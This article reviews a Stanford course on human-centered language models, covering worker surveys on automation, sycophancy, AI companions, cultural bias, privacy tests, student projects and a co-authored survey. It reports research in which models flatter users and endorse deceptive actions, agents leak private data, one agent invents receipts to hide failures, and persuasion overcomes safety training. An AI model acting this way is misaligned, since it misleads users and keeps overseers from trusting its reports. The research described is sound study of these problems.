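In 2025, Yijia Shao and colleagues, including Yang, surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations, using an AI interviewer that could talk with them aloud. The workers rated 844 tasks that can be done on a computer by how much they wanted an AI agent to do them. Yang had students guess the result before showing them that 46.1% of the tasks averaged above 3 on a 5-point scale. Tax preparers rated scheduling client appointments 5.0, while ticket agents rated tracing lost baggage 1.5.

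In the 3,618 responses with a rating of 3 or more, the most common reason for wanting help was to free up time for high-value work (about 69%). About 47% cited tedium, and the same share expected better quality. Only 19% said the task was complicated or difficult, so workers mostly wanted help with tasks they could already do.

The researchers then combined these wishes with AI experts' ratings of what agents could do. This produced the four zones Yang used in class.

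| | Agents are capable | Agents are not yet capable |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers want automation** | "Green light" | R&D opportunity |
| **Workers don't want automation** | "Red light" | Low priority |

Yang argued that current investment doesn't match what workers want. The zones are useful for showing this, but the capability ratings are from 2025. As agents improve, tasks move from right to left in the table, so tasks that workers don't want automated can enter the red-light zone even if no worker changes their mind. The desire ratings are also limited, because workers can say which tasks they would like to hand over but not whether their employer will let them keep the time saved.

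The study also rated how much human involvement each task needs, on a scale from H1 (the agent works alone) to H5 (the task depends entirely on the person), with an equal partnership at H3. Among skills, analyzing data ranked first by average wage but 17th by how much human involvement experts thought it needed. Training and teaching others ranked 21st by wage and second by involvement. If the experts are right, some of today's best-paid skills are among the easier ones to hand to an agent.

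### Sycophancy and overreliance

A model can also leave people worse off while they enjoy using it. Myra Cheng, who gave a guest lecture in 2025 and is scheduled to give another in 2026, studied this with colleagues in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants who got sycophantic answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

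A developer who measured only satisfaction would therefore choose the more harmful model, and training on the same ratings would reinforce the problem. The experiments measured people's intentions shortly after the conversation, so they can't show how many relationships suffered in the end.

Yang taught a partial remedy from Jerry Wei and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on synthetic examples in which a claim's truth did not depend on the user's opinion. Large enough models became significantly less likely to agree with a user's mistake. The method suits claims that a developer can label true or false, but it is harder to apply to a quarrel between friends when the model has heard only one side.

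Overreliance is a related problem. In *Trust and Social Impact* (2023), Yang defined trusting an AI system as believing that it will keep certain "contracts", such as being accurate or protecting privacy. A system deserves that trust only if it can keep them, so the aim is to help users trust it the right amount. Asking users about trust may not be enough. In a study of AI-written emails by Yihe Liu, Yang and colleagues, all ten interviewees thought it inappropriate to use AI for personal messages such as condolences for a dead pet. But the emails' wording affected their trust more than the notice that AI had helped, and one interviewee forgot that AI was involved.

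### Human-like machines and companions

People attributed understanding to chatbots as early as the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple program that imitated conversation. Yang taught a newer way to measure the chatbot behaviors that encourage this. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues held multi-turn conversations with popular models and had other LLMs look for four kinds of behavior: claiming feelings or other internal states, claiming a body, claiming to be a person, and building a relationship. Relationship-building was the most common. Yang told students that human-like design can make a system easier to use, but can also increase overreliance, emotional attachment and delusional thinking.

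AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance, depend on this kind of design. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) reports that 52% of US teenagers use them at least a few times a month. The course's fourth debate prompt in 2025 was "AI companionship causes more harm than good."

There is some evidence of benefit. According to Harvard, brief chatbot conversations over one week eased loneliness, especially among people who were most isolated at the start. Issues in Science and Technology's *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions* describes studies in which PARO, a robotic seal, relieved anxiety and depression in elderly patients with dementia and often reduced their need for medication.

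The same article reports a less hopeful study, which found that people with fewer offline friends were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, but that using them did not offset the negative outcomes associated with isolation. At a Brookings (2026) panel, the legal scholar Gaia Bernstein described worse harms, including addictive design and chatbots without adequate guardrails that persuaded users to kill themselves.

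This evidence doesn't settle the debate. A week is too short to show whether someone stops seeing friends, PARO can't hold a conversation, and a companion that fails to cure isolation hasn't necessarily made it worse. Suicides are serious enough to justify safeguards even if most users benefit, but individual cases can't show the average effect. Yang left students with the question of how to support users' long-term benefit. Answering it would take studies that last much longer than a week.

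### Cultural bias

In *Culture and Values in LLMs*, Yang presented work by Tarek Naous and colleagues, who found that models often supplied Western names, foods or places where an Arab one would fit. When writing stories, the models associated Arab-named male characters with poverty and traditionalism. An unexpected source of the bias was Wikipedia, which was the most Western-centric of the Arabic text collections the researchers compared, although developers often regard it as some of the best training data.

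Models also produce caricatures when they imitate people. Cheng, Tiziano Piccardi and Yang looked for simulated people whose answers both stood out from others' and exaggerated their group's traits. They found these caricatures most often in simulations involving political ideology, race and marginalized groups. Simulated testers may therefore be least reliable for the groups that developers most often fail to recruit.

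As a remedy, Yang taught CultureBank, a collection of cultural knowledge from online communities. Its tests use situations rather than direct factual questions. For example, a question about tipping in Japan might come from a backpacker who wants to thank restaurant staff there. Fine-tuning on the collection modestly raised two models' scores, from 62.5% to 64.7% and from 64.5% to 67.5%.

### Privacy

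A model may state a privacy rule correctly and still break it. Yang illustrated this in 2024 in *Risk and Safety in LLMs* with an agent that, in its reply to a job applicant, mentioned that a rival candidate's family was having problems. PrivacyLens, by Yijia Shao, Yang and colleagues, tests for such leaks. It describes each flow of information by the type of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient and the conditions of sharing. For example, a lawyer may email details of a case to a colleague working on it, but not post them on social media.

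The researchers turned each description into a short story and then into a simulated task with tools such as email and a calendar. Models often answered correctly when asked whether sharing the information was acceptable, then shared it anyway during the task. Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39%.

Users can't easily protect themselves either. GWU's course materials *Human Factors in LLM and AI Privacy* summarize a 2026 study in which people tried to predict what a model could infer about them from "anonymous" text. They did about as well as chance, and when they rewrote the text to prevent an inference, they succeeded only about 28% of the time. Making details more general worked better than paraphrasing them.

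### How far do the safety sessions go?

The 2024 safety session followed a taxonomy by Laura Weidinger and colleagues that has six groups of risk: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards such as privacy leaks, misinformation, malicious uses, harms from human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. Under malicious uses, Yang listed disinformation, help with code for cyberattacks, fraud and manipulation, and surveillance and censorship. The text of the published slides doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons, or loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people can't stop them.

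The 2024 reading list for the session included a paper by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, who used an LLM to imitate software tools so they could look for dangerous mistakes by agents without risking real damage. The other readings covered trust, anthropomorphism, Weidinger's taxonomy and global representation.

The other editions had a similar emphasis. In 2023, *Ethics and Responsibility* (Bommasani, 2023) used the case of an Amazon hiring algorithm that discriminated against women, and Eric Wallace lectured on privacy and security. In the 2025 introduction, Yang showed that persuasive arguments can overcome a model's safety training and that a model could work out a private home's address from a photograph. She taught the agent that invented restaurant receipts as a problem of work quality, though it also bears on whether people can oversee agents that hide their failures. For 2026, Stanford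 lists a class called "Safety and Privacy in LLM Use" and the guest lecture on overreliance and sycophancy, but no session title refers to catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

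## What have the students produced?

Every student in CS 329X completes a research project. Stanford University allows teams of one to three students and recommends three. A member of the teaching staff mentors each team, which hands in:

- a proposal of one or two pages that explains the problem, why it matters and to whom, and where earlier work falls short;
- a midway report of five or six pages on the research questions, data, methods and progress, which classmates review;
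- a final paper of eight pages in the format of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

The final paper must discuss ethical issues, such as the use of data and the possible applications of the work. It must also state what each author contributed, even if a student worked alone, because the staff want to know whether anyone outside the class took part. The paper is worth 20 points, including 10 for results and 5 for methods, but none specifically for these two sections. Students have about eight weeks between the proposal and the final paper, which is enough time for a small user study but not for following users over months.

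The slides for the 2025 opening lecture list four kinds of project. Students can study human factors in an existing system, develop a method for a human-centered problem, or apply LLMs to a real-world problem for social good. They can also write a position paper or critique if they talk to the staff first. All students have to explain what is human-centered about their project.

### A simulator of schoolchildren

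According to the 2024 and 2025 slides, EMNLP 2023, a major NLP conference, accepted a course project. The 2025 slides also mention that "Eric" would return as a guest lecturer. The project was probably *Generating and Evaluating Tests for K-12 Students with Language Model Simulations* (2023), since its first author is Eric Zelikman and Yang is a co-author. But the paper's acknowledgments don't mention the course, and two other Erics, Wallace and Horvitz, gave guest lectures in 2023.

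The researchers wanted to create new versions of a silent reading test. Pupils have three minutes to read simple sentences and mark each one true or false. Their score is the number of correct answers minus wrong ones. Schools repeat the test during the year to follow pupils' progress, so they need several versions of equal difficulty. Normally, experts write each sentence, and hundreds of pupils must answer it to establish how hard it is.

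Zelikman and colleagues had GPT-4 write 861 true sentences and then make a false version of each by changing one or two words. Some results were unusable. For example, "Keys lock doors" was supposed to be false but is true, and "A hill is small and round" is true of only some hills.

To find such sentences without testing them all on children, the researchers built a simulator. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 183,782 responses from 1,962 people, most of them schoolchildren. Each training example showed some of one person's answers and response times, and the model learned to predict that person's answer and response time for one more sentence. Speed mattered because pupils' scores depended more on how fast they answered than on how often they were right.

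The researchers tested a new sentence by adding it to the records of many earlier participants and averaging the simulator's predictions. If the simulator predicts that 97% of pupils will mark a true sentence as true, the sentence is probably clear, but if it predicts only 70%, the sentence may be ambiguous.

The last step was to assemble the new versions. If the researchers had simply picked the closest match for each sentence in the original test, the first new version would have used up the best matches and later versions would have been worse. They therefore built all the versions at once, minimizing

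Σ P(a,i,j) · D(i,j).

P(a,i,j) is the probability that version a uses new sentence i in place of original sentence j, and D(i,j) is the difference between the two sentences' simulated response times. Extra penalties discouraged using a sentence twice or putting two similar sentences in one version.

Zelikman and colleagues tested this full method on 50 crowdworkers, six of whom they excluded for incomplete answers or guessing. Scores on the new version correlated at 0.92 with scores on the expert-written test. For a version made of sentences the simulator had flagged as ambiguous, the correlation was only 0.75, so the simulator could identify bad sentences without human help.

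At a California public school, 234 pupils in grades 2 to 8 took the expert-written test and then a version made from GPT-4's sentences. The correlation between the two was 0.93. For this test, people had reviewed the 260 sentences the simulator selected and removed 31. They judged 20 of those ambiguous and two dangerous, including "Babies drink gasoline." This result therefore supports using the simulator alongside expert review rather than in place of it.

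The correlations are also weaker evidence for the simulator than they seem, because a child who reads quickly will do well on almost any set of easy sentences. In a preliminary study, even unfiltered sentences gave scores that correlated well with the original test. The simulator improved the match in difficulty, which schools need to compare a pupil's fall and spring scores. Its predictions for single sentences were modestly accurate. In the school test, they correlated at 0.51 with actual response times and 0.32 with actual accuracy. A standard readability formula did worse, at 0.25 and about zero.

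Later researchers tried to simulate pupils without training a model on pupils' answers. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested 11 models on 489 questions from a national US assessment. Without special instructions, strong models did better than the average pupil in every grade. Telling a model to answer like a pupil in a particular grade changed its performance, but no combination of model and prompt matched the average pupil across subjects and grades.

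In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had more success by simulating whole classrooms. They prompted each model to answer as pupils at four skill levels and used the answers to estimate the difficulty of 631 math questions. They assumed that a pupil of ability β answers a question of difficulty δ correctly with probability σ(β − δ). This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, with a pupil and a question in place of two competing outputs. The share of simulated pupils who answered correctly correlated with real pupils' results at up to 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. Models that were worse at math predicted better, perhaps because strong models are bad at making realistic mistakes.

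These two findings are compatible, since a simulated class can rank questions in the right order and still answer too many of them correctly. Simulations therefore look useful for choosing which questions to try on real pupils, but not for replacing those pupils.

### From coursework to a survey with 58 authors

Students wrote the class report as a joint assignment in 2024. Yang outlined it, each pair of students drafted a subsection, and the teaching assistants graded the drafts. At the end of the term, Yang invited students to sign up as co-authors of a more polished version. Some continued revising it in winter 2025, mainly under Rose Wang. Caleb Ziems and Dora Zhao then rewrote most of it and added chapters.

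Ziems and colleagues published the result in May 2026 with 58 authors, including 51 student contributors. Ziems wrote the introduction and the chapter on data, and Zhao wrote the chapters on HCI and the future of work. Together with students, they wrote the chapters on training, evaluation and deployment. Michael Ryan, who led the study of alignment's effects on different countries, wrote the section on pluralism. Because the text was rewritten so much, the published version doesn't reliably show what the class thought in 2024.

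### Do human concerns belong at every stage?

The report's thesis is that human concerns belong at every stage of building a model, but data workers, developers, end users and indirect stakeholders have very unequal influence over those stages. For example, annotators choose between outputs, but a manager or client often decides which values the annotators should apply. Ziems and colleagues concede that no formula can determine which indirect stakeholders to put first. They suggest asking who is missing from the decisions and who is most likely to be harmed.

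Pretraining data provides the best evidence for the thesis. CCNet, a web dataset, excludes pages that received high perplexity scores from small language models trained on Wikipedia. A page in a minority dialect can score as high as garbled text, so the filter tends to remove both. In English, it mostly keeps text that sounds like Wikipedia, written in standard American English, in the third person and with a neutral tone. Preference training can't easily make up for the missing text.

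Ziems and colleagues recommend that developers document where their data came from and how they filtered it, obtain consent, and involve communities in creating and overseeing data about them. Opening the process to volunteers is not enough. OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations for training chatbots, had more than 13,000 contributors, but 89.1% of the annotators identified as male and their median age was 26.

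Acting early is not always better, though. Some researchers want to remove toxic text before pretraining, but others have found that including it makes toxic behavior easier to train out later. Developers who care about people at every stage could reasonably choose either approach.

Matthew Jörke wrote the report's part on the design stage, which uses two systems he had built with colleagues: GPTCoach, a chatbot that encourages physical activity, and Bloom, an app that includes it. Health experts told the researchers that a good coach stays "in the passenger seat" and helps clients find their own goals. The researchers got GPTCoach to do this, instead of simply producing advice from the user's health data, with a series of prompts and no further training.

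In a four-week randomized study of 54 people, those who had the AI coach used the app for five times as long as those who had a version without an LLM. They also reported enjoying exercise more and being kinder to themselves when they missed a goal, but average physical activity was about the same in both groups. Ziems and colleagues consider the change in beliefs the more important result. It may lead to more exercise eventually, but the study was too short to show that. The study also supports paying attention to design in particular, since the researchers achieved these effects without changing the model's data or training.

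The report favors training models to adapt to individuals and communities, and to keep adapting as people change. This requires deciding which preferences to follow. Someone learning a new subject may keep asking for direct answers. A model that learns from this behavior will give them, while one that follows the person's stated goal of learning will offer hints. For languages other than English, Ziems and colleagues warn against relying on text translated from English, which can lack the cultural context of text by native speakers.

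Their main advice on evaluation is to consider people's experience of a model and its effects on society as well as its outputs. They recommend methods such as "centaur evaluation", which scores a person and a model working together. They also point out that studies with people can be badly run. Researchers who examined tasks on Amazon's crowdwork platform found technical problems, such as unclear instructions, in 25% of them, and judged that 35% of those who posted tasks paid poorly or very badly.

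For deployment, the report asks for three properties: interpretability, steerability (how far people can direct a model's behavior) and safety. They often support each other. If developers understand a model's internal workings, they may be able to find and remove what causes a harmful behavior. But Ziems and colleagues concede that the properties also conflict:

- Making a model adapt more closely to each user can weaken its safety rules, while strict rules can stop it from meeting legitimate needs.
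- Preference training can make a model harder to interpret. Different reward functions can produce similar behavior, so researchers can't tell from the behavior alone which one the training used.

These conflicts expose the main weakness of the thesis, which covers when developers should think about people but not what to do when human concerns compete. Flattery, for example, sets a user's preferences against their long-term interests. The report describes a partial solution, Controllable Safety Alignment, which lets authorized users change a model's safety rules in plain language without retraining it, though someone still has to decide who is authorized and how much they can change.

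The report also acknowledges that most developers have little incentive to share control with the communities their models affect. As an alternative, it cites BigScience, in which more than 1,000 researchers built the multilingual model BLOOM and documented their decisions publicly. Such projects widen participation but make coordination and accountability harder. The thesis is most convincing as a warning that early choices can do damage that later training won't repair, and less useful for settling disputes over what a model should do.

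### The future-of-work chapter

The final chapter applies the framework to work, where the interests of workers, employers, shareholders and customers differ. Shao's survey found that workers often want help with different tasks from those that attract investment. Some workers use personal chatbot accounts because their employer's tools don't meet their needs. Customers may get faster service from an LLM, but many in the US still prefer to talk to a person.

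Employers hope AI will raise productivity, and several experiments have found that people finish individual tasks faster with it, but its effect on whole jobs is more complicated. A study of 200 employees at a US technology company found that AI led them to take on more tasks and increased their mental load. Some teachers spend extra time checking a model's output. Workers may also lose skills if a model does the whole task for them, although those who question and revise its output may keep learning. Novices are at particular risk because they tend to rely on AI more heavily and less critically than experts.

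Ziems and colleagues recommend building models that can judge when to act, when to hand a task back and when to ask for help. They don't want a person to approve every step, since needless checks slow work down. They also call for measures of productivity that include quality, interviews that reveal hidden work, and training in how to use AI. These proposals are sensible, but model developers can't carry out most of them. Employers decide how to measure productivity and whether staff get time to learn. They may profit from faster work now even if employees lose skills they will need later.

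### A version for executives

*Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Zhao, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) adapts the class report for company executives. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence published this industry brief in July, and its five authors include Yang. The brief argues that human-centered design is a competitive advantage because, as models become similar in capability, companies will compete on how well their products serve people.

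Five of the brief's seven recommendations closely follow the class report: diversify data, invest in interaction design, evaluate real-world effects, design for collaboration, and consider long-term harms such as overreliance. The other two concern how a company organizes itself. Zhao and colleagues want someone to be accountable for a system throughout its life, including for the decision to withdraw it when it no longer serves users well. They also want companies to run pilots with the people affected and share the lessons across departments.

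The business case is plausible where bad design costs a company money. A system that misleads customers can lead to complaints, lawsuits and a damaged reputation. But the brief gives no figures for these costs, and what benefits users doesn't always sell. Participants in Cheng's experiments preferred the sycophantic models. Bloom's users spent five times as long in the app without becoming more active, and a company that measures engagement would count the extra time as a success. The business case for treating data workers well is even weaker, because customers rarely see how a company treats them.
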